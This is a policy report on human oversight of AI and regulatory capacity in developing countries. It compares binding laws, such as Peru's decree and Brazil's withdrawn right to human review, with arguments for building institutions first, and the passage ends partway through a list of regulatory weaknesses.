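# Human Oversight and AI Governance Capacity in the Global South

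## What human oversight requires, and how unevenly it is available

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of arrangements that let people understand, question, override or stop an AI system. Clinics, banks, schools, police forces and welfare offices now use such systems, but most of the reviewers, testers, regulators and courts that could check them are in rich countries, not in the developing countries often called the Global South. Governments, researchers and companies disagree about what to do. Some want binding law now, while others would build expertise first and regulate narrowly. A third group places the duty on those who build and fund AI, and a fourth wants technological independence and an equal vote on the rules.

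In his foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, a worldwide survey of AI governance (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), Vilas Dhar gives the illustration of a worker who labels medical images so that a model can learn to tell a tumour from healthy tissue. Dhar heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropic funder of AI work. The worker is paid per task, monitored by software and ranked by a system they cannot see. If such a worker's ranking dropped overnight and the tasks stopped coming, a supervisor at the labelling company might look into it, provided the supervisor could see what the software recorded and had the authority to reverse the ranking. An outside tester could check whether the system marks down everyone with a slow internet connection. A labour inspector could order the company to explain itself, and a court could make it pay. The worker's chances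 of getting an explanation or redress depend heavily on where they live. Only two of the 39 African countries in the survey had a government framework on protecting workers from AI-related harm.

### Three levels of oversight

The supervisor would do case review, in which a person checks one AI output or decision before or after it takes effect. The tester would do system evaluation, which is structured testing of a system's data, behaviour or effects. An audit is an independent evaluation of one specific system, with documented findings. The inspector and the court are part of public regulation, in which the state sets rules and can compel firms to follow them.

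These levels catch different errors. A supervisor who looks at one worker's ranking may learn that the worker was ill that week, which no aggregate test would show. But if the software marks down workers across a whole region, each case can look plausible, and only a test across thousands of cases will reveal the pattern. Neither the supervisor nor the tester can force the company to change anything.

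The best-known legal statement of what case review demands is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for allocating tasks to workers or monitoring their performance. The provider, meaning the firm that builds or supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer must be able to:

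- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

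The EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm any match made by a remote identification system, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

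Most of that list concerns the overseer rather than the machine, and it assumes that such people are available. A stop button is easy to provide, but it is much harder to find someone who knows how often a tumour classifier errs on a particular hospital's scanners, can read the manual in the language it came in, and can overrule the software without risking their job.

The Act also has limited reach and does not cover a contractor in Nairobi that ranks its own local workers. Some developing countries have written comparable rights into their own laws. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law, for instance, lets people ask for human intervention in solely automated decisions. An Ethiopian worker who invokes that right still needs a reviewer who can do what Article 14 describes, and an authority to turn to if the employer ignores the request.

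The capacity to evaluate AI systems is also in short supply, and much of the shortage has to do with language. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. The panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026 and a shorter brief on national capacity in November. The UN Innovation Network (UNIN) summarises the November brief in its *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Models perform substantially worse in many under-represented languages, and users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages (those with little digital text or speech for training and testing). Testers who work only in English will miss both problems. The panel points to test sets that countries develop with native speakers, but these also require people who can build and run them.

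### What regulatory capacity consists of

Regulatory capacity is what a state needs to make its rules effective: legal powers, staff, money, technical access, working courts and leverage over firms. A regulator that receives the image labeller's complaint needs the legal power to demand the records behind the ranking, or the company can refuse. It needs staff who can read those records, and money to keep those staff when private firms try to hire them. It needs technical access because the labelling company may rent the software from a foreign supplier and have access only to a dashboard. If the company contests the order, a court must rule soon enough for the ruling to matter to the worker. The regulator also needs leverage over the supplier, which may leave the market rather than comply, and a small market gives it little reason to stay.

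A shortage of one part of oversight can make the others ineffective. A regulator with a strong statute but no engineers has to take the company's word for how the software works, and good engineers can do little if a supplier will not release its records.

Some of these shortages extend well beyond poor countries. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, according to the UN panel's July report, quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*. Technical access is also limited, since government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to a passage from the same report carried by Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. Developing countries stand out for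 their lack of leverage. The panel counted 118 countries, predominantly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, IPS News reports.

Even rich countries' procedures have gaps. Among members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, 83% have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before a public agency starts using a system. The figures come from *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, Boechat's (2026) account of the UN panel's November brief.

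The two forewords to the index disagree about what most constrains oversight in the Global South. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, sees weak implementation as a single development problem in which governments lack financing, technical evaluation capacity, institutional bandwidth and bargaining power. Dhar thinks the usual talk of a "capacity deficit" misidentifies the problem. In his view, these countries have the legal skill and the ideas but lack bargaining power, because they depend on the technologies they are trying to regulate and cannot yet replace them. The difference matters for policy because training courses do not increase bargaining power. The index cannot settle the disagreement because its researchers recorded only what governments adopted and did, and a missing oversight body looks the same in such data whether the government could not staff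 one or was afraid to create one.

### Which countries the Global South includes

Adams and colleagues follow a UN classification in which the Global South means the developing economies, 98 of the 135 countries they studied. The group includes China, Singapore and Brazil as well as Chad and small island states. The index scores how well countries govern AI on a 100-point scale. Brazil scores 63.3 and ranks 11th in the world, just ahead of Spain, while Nigeria scores 45.9, Chad 6.5 and South Sudan 4.0. Scores vary so widely that an average describes hardly any of the countries in the group.

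Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, try to replace the average with types. They place countries on two dimensions. Capability, or what a country can do, covers five areas: infrastructure such as data centres and electricity; research; capital and industry; skills; and institutions and regulation. Orientation is what a government wants from AI policy. Crossing the two gives four types:

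- development-first, where governments steer AI toward development goals (most members of the African Union);
- rule-balancing, where they adapt outside rules on safety and compliance (the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN);
- sovereignty-shaping, where they pursue technological and regulatory autonomy (India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia);
- external-embedding, where they work mainly through regional and UN frameworks (Pacific and Caribbean island states).

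Capability is the main explanatory factor in this scheme, because Cai and Guan hold that it determines which choices a government has. They also treat China as a separate pole alongside the United States and the EU, whereas the index counts it as part of the South, so the two sources define the South slightly differently.

The types help explain what governments ask for in negotiations, but they are less useful for telling whether anyone in a given country can get an AI decision reviewed. Brazil and Saudi Arabia belong to the same type but score 30 points apart on the index. Within ASEAN, scores range from 12 for Myanmar to 45 for Singapore. The African Union includes both Nigeria and South Sudan. The notion of capability also covers more than regulatory capacity. By Cai and Guan's figures, Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the United States' total. This limits what African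 firms can build, but a country without a chip industry can still employ inspectors.

### How the index measures governance

The Global Index on Responsible AI is the largest data set on the subject. Researchers in each country answered up to 382 questions about what the government and civil society had done between 1 November 2023 and 30 September 2025, and a second team reviewed the answers. They assessed 376 government frameworks (laws, policies, strategies, guidelines) and 828 government initiatives.

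The score combines five equally weighted subjects: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. For each subject $d$ there are three ingredients on a scale of 0 to 100: government policy $P_d$, civil society engagement $C_d$, and enabling conditions $E_d$ such as the rule of law, which come from other organisations' data. The final score is

$$u \times \frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\left(0.6\,P_d + 0.1\,C_d + 0.3\,E_d\right)$$

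where $u$ is a penalty for governments that themselves deploy AI in unacceptable ways, mass biometric surveillance for example. With no documented category of such use $u$ is 1, with one it is 0.96, and with four or more it is 0.90.

South Africa and Libya score almost the same under these weights, at 29.7 and 29.2. South Africa scores much higher on enabling conditions (62.7 against 32.5), but Libya scores higher on AI policy (32.0 against 10.8), which counts double. Someone with a complaint about an AI system would probably still prefer to bring it in South Africa. The penalty is mild. At its maximum, it lowers China's score from 48.4, the average of its five subject scores, to 43.6, which is still above India's. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may not capture how severe the misuse is.

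The evidence also limits the index. It relies on public documents, so it is more likely to detect AI misuse by an open government than by a secretive one, and it doesn't count informal oversight. It omits laws from after September 2025 and covers only countries where the team could recruit a suitable researcher.

The treatment of EU law matters most for comparisons between North and South. Adams and colleagues counted the AI Act and two other EU regulations once for each of the 21 member states in the sample, on ten topics including human oversight. Between the index's first and second editions, they recorded 76 cases in which a topic gained enforceable rules, 67 in the North and nine in the South. The AI Act accounts for 51 of the 67. Without it, the North would have 16 cases to the South's nine, though the 16 come from a much smaller group of countries.

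### Oversight on paper and in practice

The average score on the index is 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South. Southern governments' frameworks covered an average of 2.5 of the index's topics in the first edition and 4.7 in the second. Soft law, meaning strategies and guidelines without legal force, accounts for 78% of topic coverage in the South, compared with 42% in the North.

The implementation gap is the difference between the rules a government has adopted and the action it has taken to carry them out. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the South, which implies roughly two thirds in the North. The test was lenient, since a single government activity on the topic counted as evidence. Training was the most common activity, with 70 countries running courses or workshops to put a framework into effect. Only 28 had an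 independent oversight body (another passage of the index gives 29), and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. Training may well help case reviewers, but it does not give labellers anywhere to send a complaint.

For human oversight in particular, the annexes of the index give a score by region and the share of countries with a framework or a government initiative on the topic. Converted into numbers of countries, the shares look like this:

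| Region (countries in the index) | Average score on human oversight | Countries with a framework | Countries with a government initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (39) | 24 | 15 | 5 |
| Asia and Oceania (30) | 26 | 13 | 9 |
| Caribbean (8) | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| South and Central America (14) | 31 | 6 | 3 |
| Middle East (10) | 37 | 7 | 3 |
| Europe (32) | 58 | 27 | 12 |
| Northern America (2) | 63 | 2 | 1 |
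| World (135) | 34 | 72 | 35 |

The regions do not correspond exactly to North and South. Asia and Oceania includes Australia, Japan and New Zealand, which probably raise its average.

The last column gives an upper limit on the implementation rate, because some governments run initiatives on oversight without any framework behind them. Even if all 35 countries with an initiative also had a framework, fewer than half of the 72 with a framework would have acted on it. In Africa, at most five out of 15 would have. The true figures are probably somewhat lower. On transparency, the same calculation gives a maximum of 49%, and Adams and colleagues report an actual rate of 40%.

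Europe's ceiling is not high either, at 12 of 27. It leads Asia and Oceania by a wide margin on frameworks (84% of countries against 43%) but only narrowly on initiatives (38% against 30%). This is partly because the index counts EU law for every member state but counts initiatives only where a national government took them. Much of Europe's high score on human oversight therefore reflects legal text, most of it recent, though that text is binding. Across all topics in the index, binding rules cover 46% of possible cases in Europe but only 3% in the Middle East, even though seven of ten Middle Eastern countries have a framework on human oversight. Africa trails Europe on all these measures, though its binding coverage, at just under 5%, is slightly above the Middle East's.

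People cannot ask for a review of a machine's decision if they do not know that a machine was involved. Only 18% of countries have a framework that requires the government to publicly disclose the AI systems it uses, and none of the 39 African countries does.

### How many people use AI

AI use is also growing in the Global South, from a lower base. Between April and June 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, which produces text or images on request, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. Boechat reports these figures from the UN panel's November brief. The panel probably got them from Microsoft, because the Chinese technology site IT之家 cites identical figures from Microsoft's report on the same quarter in *微软报告* (2026).

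Microsoft bases its estimates of generative AI use on anonymised usage data from its own platforms, scaled up to each country's population aged 15 to 64. Coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, which makes the estimates there less certain, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Other methods give very different totals. Adams and colleagues cite a Stanford University estimate that 53% of the world's population has adopted generative AI, while Microsoft's global figure for the second quarter is 18.8%.

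The gap in generative AI use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the South's rate has stayed at about 56 or 57% of the North's. Microsoft (2026) estimated use at 24.7% in the North and 14.1% in the South in the second half of 2025, a gap of 10.6 points, and at 27.5% and 15.4% in the first quarter of 2026, a gap of 12.1 points. In the second quarter the gap was 12.6 points. These averages also hide large differences between countries. In Singapore, 64.3% of working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter, nearly twice the share in the United States.

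All of these figures count people who use AI tools themselves. An image labeller is not counted for being ranked by software, nor a welfare applicant for being scored by an agency's model. According to the UN panel, about two billion people were still offline in 2026, but a bank or ministry can run an AI system on their records anyway. Low AI use in a country is therefore weak evidence that its people have little need for human oversight of AI.

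## The case for binding protections now

Banks and ministries in the Global South already apply AI to people who never chose to use it. Adams and colleagues argue in the index that governments should give those people enforceable rights now, without waiting for expert regulators. Digital rights groups such as TEDIC in Paraguay make the same argument, and legislators in Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills with the same aim.

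### Why law should come first

One argument for binding protections now is that AI has already caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures and misuse, recorded a 46% increase in incidents in 2025, according to Adams and colleagues. Growing press attention may explain part of that increase, and harm in countries where few reporters cover AI may go unrecorded. The data labellers and content moderators behind AI models have given more direct evidence, describing low pay, traumatic material, intense productivity targets and few ways to challenge their conditions.

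Soft law offers these people no remedy. A national strategy can commit a ministry to fairness, but someone the ministry treats unfairly generally cannot sue under it. Most AI rules in the Global South are soft law, as is the African Union's continental strategy of July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes that strategy as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument. Advocates of binding law now doubt that the instrument will follow by itself. In his foreword to the index, Dhar warns that once nearly every government can point to a commitment, the pressure to turn those commitments into protections can fade.

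Governments also use AI themselves, which gives them a reason to keep the rules soft, and a voluntary guideline leaves them to judge their own use. In 35 of 135 countries, Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that the state had deployed AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, the rule of law or democracy. More than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance. Yet frameworks cover the state's own use of AI in only 31% of possible cases, compared with 42% across all subjects.

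Colombia has gone further, using two offices that existed long before anyone proposed an AI regulator. In 2025, its attorney general's and ombudsman's offices issued a binding directive that requires public bodies to disclose what their algorithmic systems are for, what data they use and who developed them. The directive also provides for access to the source code or a meaningful explanation.

The last step in the argument addresses the worry that poor states cannot yet enforce such laws. On this view, legal obligations lead institutions to build the capacity they lack. A hospital has little reason to pay for an audit of its triage software until a law requires one, and a finance ministry has little reason to fund a regulator that has nothing to enforce. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, a post for TEDIC, Sequera Buzarquis calls for mandatory independent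 audits of high-risk systems before deployment, modelled on financial audits. She also wants legal instruments to require dedicated funding for multilingual evaluations and regional testing centres.

Brazil followed this order with personal data. Congress passed a data protection law in 2018, and the authority that enforces it began work only in late 2020. Evidence from other countries is weaker. Northern governments have binding rules more often than Southern ones and act on their frameworks more often, but they are also richer, so the index cannot show that binding law is the reason. The EU's AI Act is too recent to resolve the question, because its duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply when data collection for the index ended. Adams and colleagues don't expect law to be enough by itself, so they want governments to build oversight bodies and audit capacity alongside binding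 minimum rules in areas such as public-sector AI, children's rights, labour and redress.

### What the new laws give people

Peru, Ethiopia and Kyrgyzstan have recently adopted binding rules that let a person check or challenge an automated decision, though the rules work in different ways.

Peru's Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, published in September 2025, implements an earlier law on promoting AI. As Adams and colleagues describe it, the decree requires human review of AI-based systems so that decisions are ethical, fair and respectful of fundamental rights. This duty falls on whoever runs the system and does not appear to depend on a complaint. AI used in employment, education or access to essential services counts as high-risk and needs a human rights impact assessment beforehand. The high-risk duties also apply to systems that affect recruitment, working conditions or the allocation of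 tasks, which would probably include the software that ranks an image labeller. The decree sets enforceable obligations on 13 of the index's 17 policy topics, more than any other Southern country has adopted.

Under Ethiopia's data protection law, Proclamation 1321/2024, the right to human review takes effect only when the affected person asks. Employers must tell staff about automated decision-making and profiling. Someone facing a solely automated decision can then request human intervention, express their views and contest the outcome.

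The right applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. If a loan officer clicks "approve" on whatever the software recommends, the bank can argue that a human made the decision and that the right never arose. EU data protection law has similar wording, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap by treating a credit score as an automated decision where lenders draw strongly on it. That ruling does not bind Ethiopian courts.

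The Digital Code that Kyrgyzstan adopted in 2025 lets people object to automated decision-making and appeal to a regulator or a court. The option of going to court helps where the regulator is slow or barely exists. But a right to object is weaker than a right to have a person review the case. The remedy depends on what the regulator or judge orders.

Labour law can also provide binding protections. Uruguay's Law 20.396 of 2025 lets a delivery rider whose app suspends their account demand a written explanation. The law covers automated decisions that affect working conditions and guarantees self-employed platform workers the right to bargain collectively. Mexico requires platform companies to explain how customer ratings and other factors affect the work they assign. Such laws are still rare, since only 13% of Southern countries in the index have any framework for protecting workers from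 AI-related harm.

Kazakhstan and Vietnam adopted general AI laws too late for the index to include them. Kazakhstan's president signed one in November 2025, Vietnam's National Assembly passed the other in December, and both took effect in early 2026. Both laws sort AI systems by risk and place heavier duties on those who build or run the riskier ones. Kazakhstan's law also bans some uses, including social scoring.

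A binding rule does not necessarily protect people from AI systems. Bangladesh's Cyber Security Ordinance of 2025 makes it a crime to use digital tools, including AI, to create or spread harmful content such as misinformation. Adams and colleagues present it as a good example of a law that deals with human harms, and it does address real abuses, including sexual harassment and child abuse material. But it works by punishing users. It also gives the state another power over what people publish, and Bangladesh is among the 35 states with evidence of unacceptable AI use.

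The bills in Nigeria and Kenya show how uneven the drafting can be. Four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024. One, on controlling the use of AI, lists ethical principles and penalties and calls for risk assessment. Okolo and Raji judge that it fails to sort risks into levels and lacks the legal and technical detail needed to make developers and deployers follow its principles. Kenya's bill would create a professional society for robotics and AI and require licences. Critics say it is too narrow, lacks effective enforcement and could hold back innovation.

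### How Brazil lost its right to human review

Brazil wrote a clear right to human review into law in 2018 and then removed it before it took effect. Article 20 of the data protection law (LGPD) let people request a review "by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing of their data. The right covered decisions that affected a person's interests, including those that profiled them as workers, consumers or borrowers.

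In December 2018, days before leaving office, President Michel Temer issued a provisional measure, a decree with immediate legal force that lapses unless Congress converts it into law. The measure created the data protection authority and deleted the words "by a natural person". When Congress converted the measure in 2019, it restored a softer version that required a person to carry out the review, but under rules from the new authority that could take account of a firm's size and how much data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019. He argued that the requirement would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups, and would disrupt credit analysis. Congress let the veto stand.

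Brazilians can therefore still demand a review, but a bank that refuses a loan by algorithm can use another algorithm to conduct it. Article 20 does require the bank to explain its criteria and procedures on request, subject to trade secrets, and if the bank invokes secrecy, the authority may audit the system for discrimination. But an applicant whose payslip the software misread has no guarantee that a person will check it.

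Bill 2338/2023, the general AI bill, would restore human review for high-risk systems. The Senate's version gives affected people the right to an explanation, to contest the result and to human review, qualified by the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Unlike the original Article 20, it covers only high-risk systems, but it would let people contest a system's recommendations and predictions as well as fully automated decisions. A loan applicant could therefore contest a decision even if a loan officer had approved whatever the software suggested.

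The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. According to the Senate's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, only four senators registered votes against. The Chamber of Deputies has been much slower:

- A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, by the count of the research group Data Privacy Brasil (2025).
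- In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. The rapporteur was still writing his report, and Motta wanted agreement with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*.
- In July the vote slipped until after the October elections, as the technology site Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).
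- On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

*Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reported that the bill was still in the Chamber in early November. Later that month, the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, said he wanted flexible governance mechanisms that could keep up with the technology, and he stressed keeping people at the centre of decisions (Borges, 2026, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*). His remarks are compatible with either a strong or a weak right to human review.

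A separate consumer bill might restore the right sooner. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved it on 23 June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Consumers could appeal an automated decision, such as a credit assessment, and ask for a person to review it. They could also ask which criteria the system used, within the limits of trade secrecy. Companies would have to audit their systems for bias, according to Mann's *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth* (2026).

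Neither explanation in the index's forewords fully accounts for Brazil's experience. Opp stresses missing resources and Dhar dependence on foreign technology, but Brazil had the expertise to draft the right, and the stated reason for removing it was the cost to companies operating in Brazil. Advocates of early law see this as a reason to act quickly. In 2018 few firms had built their business around automated decisions that nobody reviews, and with each year of delay, more firms stand to lose from a review requirement. Brazil's case also shows that a statutory right can disappear within months if affected companies object and nobody yet relies on it.

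### The rights-based objection to risk-based regulation

Some advocates of binding law also object to its usual form, risk-based regulation, which sorts AI systems by how much harm they might do and sets duties for each level, as the EU AI Act does. Rights-based regulation starts from the rights each person already has under constitutional and human rights law. Sequera Buzarquis argues that the risk-based approach relies on cost-benefit calculations of potential harm and in practice often favours technical assessments over human rights.

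Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly rejects 2% of 100,000 applicants. A regulator who weighs harms against benefits might accept this, particularly if clerks used to wrongly reject 3%. On a rights-based view, though, each of the 2,000 people refused money they are entitled to is owed an explanation and a correction, however well the system performs on average. Some systems would be unacceptable even if they performed better. Sequera Buzarquis wants moratoria on those she considers incompatible with human rights law, including invasive mass surveillance and predictive policing based on demographic characteristics.

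She is also wary of regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under supervision and looser rules. Paraguay's technology ministry told a congressional hearing that the country should test sandboxes before writing any AI law. She objects that the tests use real people's data and experiences without clear guarantees about what happens to them when something fails. She cites research by Lucía Camacho, who studied AI sandboxes in Latin America and Europe and found only generic references to fundamental rights. Camacho does not reject sandboxes, but she wants citizens to help design them.

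The contrast between rights and risk is less sharp in actual legislation. Peru's decree combines high-risk categories with human rights impact assessments, and Brazil's bill combines risk levels with a list of individual rights. Combining them makes sense because each covers gaps in the other. A right to review usually helps only after a decision has gone wrong, and only if the person notices and complains. A duty to test the welfare software before launch could have spared many of the 2,000 applicants the trouble. Risk levels miss harmful uses that legislators fail to foresee, but a general right can cover them.

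Sequera Buzarquis also argues that regulatory frameworks often assume mature institutions and stable administrations, which rarely exist in many Southern countries, including Paraguay. She concludes that countries should adapt their laws to local conditions instead of importing the EU's. Someone more sceptical of early regulation could use the same observation to argue for a much shorter law.

### Using a right before a regulator exists

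Courts can apply a right even if no agency enforces it. A claimant needs a lawyer, some evidence and a judge, and in most countries all three are easier to find than a team of AI inspectors. Sequera Buzarquis recommends strategic litigation, in which a group picks a case for its wider effect, because one well-documented case can change the practice of a whole industry or part of government.

In 2018, before Brazil's data protection authority existed, the consumer group Idec sued the operator of a São Paulo metro line over advertising screens with cameras that read passengers' faces and inferred their emotions. A judge ordered the cameras off that same year.

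Conditions in Brazil were favourable because established consumer law let Idec sue on behalf of the public and the cameras were in plain view. A loan applicant or welfare claimant, by contrast, may never learn that software was involved. Groups that investigate AI can also face legal pressure and reprisals, as Sequera Buzarquis points out, and judges in some countries rarely rule against the state. One victory may change less in Latin America than she suggests, because rulings in the region's civil-law systems usually bind later courts less than they do in countries such as Kenya or India.

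Even so, the reply answers the strongest form of the objection, that a right is useless until a regulator exists. It is less convincing for decisions made in large numbers. A court can shut off a set of cameras with a single order, but if it orders a welfare agency to have a person review every contested refusal, the agency still has to find and pay qualified reviewers.

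## The case for building capacity first and regulating narrowly

The shortage of qualified reviewers is part of a wider problem. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) argue that governments are adopting ambitious AI rules without the institutions to enforce them. Both worked in Bangladesh's civil service before studying AI at the University of Melbourne. They want governments to put a few basics in place, such as a single funded regulator and trained officials, before trying to regulate AI across the whole economy. They also say that harm is already happening and that governments should not wait. Their dispute with advocates of early law is therefore mostly about how much to regulate at once.

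### The harm an unenforced rule can do

Chowdhury and Das think a framework that nobody can enforce is worse than openly having none. Citizens may believe they have a protection that they lack, investors may expect stable rules where no regulator functions, and the government gets to look ready for AI. Chowdhury and Das add that the people most exposed to AI, such as rural women, informal workers and speakers of languages that AI handles badly, are the least likely to invoke a right that exists on paper. This is a serious objection to relying on the courts, since a farm labourer refused a benefit rarely has a lawyer.

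These two points are in tension, because people who never invoke a protection have often never heard of it, and so can hardly have been misled by it. Chowdhury and Das offer no survey or other evidence of false beliefs. An investor can also find out fairly easily whether a regulator has an office.

Their point about officials is stronger. New regulatory bodies in Bangladesh start with staff on loan from other ministries. Chowdhury and Das expect the planned data authority to open with about a dozen people from the government's technology division, most of them with no background in machine learning. If they spend their first two years drafting assessment forms for every industry, nobody will be free to visit a lender whose software is already rejecting applicants.

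Public debt also leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policy, David Grigorian warns in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, November 2026). He recommends that they adopt AI by improving governance and the conditions for business. He is writing about subsidies rather than regulation, but an AI regulator has to compete for the same tight budget.

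### What became of four national plans

Bangladesh's interim government published a draft National AI Policy for 2026–2030 in January 2026. Chowdhury and Das count seven regulatory bodies in it. Hasan reports in *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services* that the draft would ban social scoring and indiscriminate biometric surveillance, and would require impact assessments and strict human oversight for high-risk uses such as healthcare and credit. An independent committee would audit systems for bias and could recommend suspending them. Deployers of high-risk AI would be liable for harm regardless of intent.

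Wasif (2026), in *Bangladesh's AI Moment*, found little capacity to carry out these provisions. The agency meant to coordinate the policy was not operating, and the draft gave no date for it to start. The oversight committee needed an Act of Parliament that nobody had drafted. Hasan reports an innovation fund of 2 to 2.5 billion taka (roughly $16 million to $20 million) through 2030, but it was for research and commercialisation, so it would not have paid for inspectors. Wasif does credit the draft with leaving much sectoral oversight to existing ministries, which the World Bank recommends for countries with limited regulatory capacity. In that respect, the draft copied the EU's model less than Chowdhury and Das suggest.

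The draft had still not become policy by the summer. Bangladesh elected a new government in February. In July its technology minister told a conference in Shanghai that the country was formulating a national AI policy, the state news agency BSS reported in *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy* (2026). Three weeks later an adviser to the prime minister said the work would begin in the fourth quarter, according to BSS's *Rehan Asif Asad outlines govt's five priorities for ICT, telecom* (2026).

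On 10 April parliament made the interim government's ordinances on personal data and data management permanent, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026). People can now sue companies and the government over breaches of their data. The laws also require the government to set up a data authority, but companies were still asking for one in August, which fits Chowdhury and Das's account. Still, the data laws survived the change of government and the AI policy so far has not, which supports those who want law early.

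The other three plans had also stalled when Chowdhury and Das wrote in April 2026:

- Ghana launched its AI strategy in October 2023, but the cabinet approved it only in February 2026. The Responsible AI Office that the strategy promised did not exist.
- Rwanda approved its policy in April 2023 at an estimated cost of $76.5 million over five years. It had raised $1.2 million that year, about 1.6% of the total, and its Responsible AI Office had not opened.
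- Indonesia's strategy dates from 2020 and runs to 2045. The AI ethics council it called for did not exist, and the police were using facial recognition without a legal framework.

The Rwandan percentage is less damning than it looks because it compares a five-year budget with the money available in the year of adoption. It shows that Rwanda adopted the policy before securing the funding, but not how much it raised afterwards. Chowdhury and Das treat Rwanda as a partial success. Its policy concentrates on problems such as access to healthcare and farm productivity, and the share of people online rose from 26% in 2020 to 62% in 2024. Ghana's office had been waiting only two months since cabinet approval, so the longer delay there was political.

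Since 2020, Indonesia has advanced its AI governance mainly by producing more documents. In August 2025 its communications ministry consulted the public on a national AI roadmap and ethics guidelines. A ransomware attack in June 2024 illustrates the case for building basic capacity first. It disabled a national data centre and disrupted more than 200 public bodies, and officials admitted that most of the data at the site had no backup.

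The four documents are strategies and policies, not laws, despite the title of Chowdhury and Das's article. Advocates of binding law would say that the documents' failure is what one should expect from soft law. Indonesia's 2022 data protection law is better evidence for Chowdhury and Das's argument. It lets people object to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and it provides for an agency to enforce its rules, but that agency did not exist when the two-year transition ended in October 2024.

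### Copying the form of an institution

In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock explain why such plans keep appearing. They compare what governments can do to mimicry in biology, where a harmless snake scares off predators because it has a venomous snake's colours. Donors, lenders and foreign investors can easily see whether a country has an independent agency or a modern law, but they find it much harder to see whether the agency does its job. Governments therefore earn approval by setting up the agency or passing the law. Officials who try an unfamiliar arrangement take a personal risk, usually for no reward, even if it might suit local conditions better.

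Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also argue that a task far beyond an institution's capacity can damage it. They call this premature load bearing. Suppose a new regulator must approve an impact assessment for every high-risk AI system in the country and has two people to read them. As a backlog builds, the two officials start to approve whatever looks complete, and companies learn that a tidy form is enough. By the time a dangerous system arrives, the office routinely approves assessments without scrutiny, and hiring a third reader will not easily change that.

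Customs data give some support for the idea. In a 1994 study of import records from Jamaica, Kenya and Pakistan, Pritchett and Geeta Sethi found that the duty actually collected rose much less than one for one with the official rate. Above a certain rate it stopped rising, because higher rates gave importers more reason to seek exemptions or evade. A demanding AI rule creates a similar incentive, and AI systems are harder to inspect than imported goods.

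*Building State Capability* recommends choosing a specific problem that people in the country want solved, trying small changes, checking the results often and extending what works. This theory supports narrow regulation well, but it gives much less support to building capacity *first*, because it holds that institutions become capable by doing the work. Training staff for a regulator that does not regulate copies the appearance of a capable institution without its function. Officials learn to assess a credit-scoring model by being responsible for overseeing one, and for that they need at least a narrow legal power to demand the lender's records.

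### The economics of regulating in a poor state

Economists reached a related view by studying electricity, water and telephone companies. Jean-Jacques Laffont, in *Regulation and Development* (2005), asked how the best rules change when the state itself is weak. Antonio Estache and Liam Wren-Lewis extended the analysis in *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (2009). They distinguish four weaknesses:

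- limited capacity, where the regulator lacks the staff, money or information to judge what a company reports;
- limited commitment, where companies doubt that the government will keep to its own rules;
- limited accountability, where officials can serve themselves or the company instead of the public;
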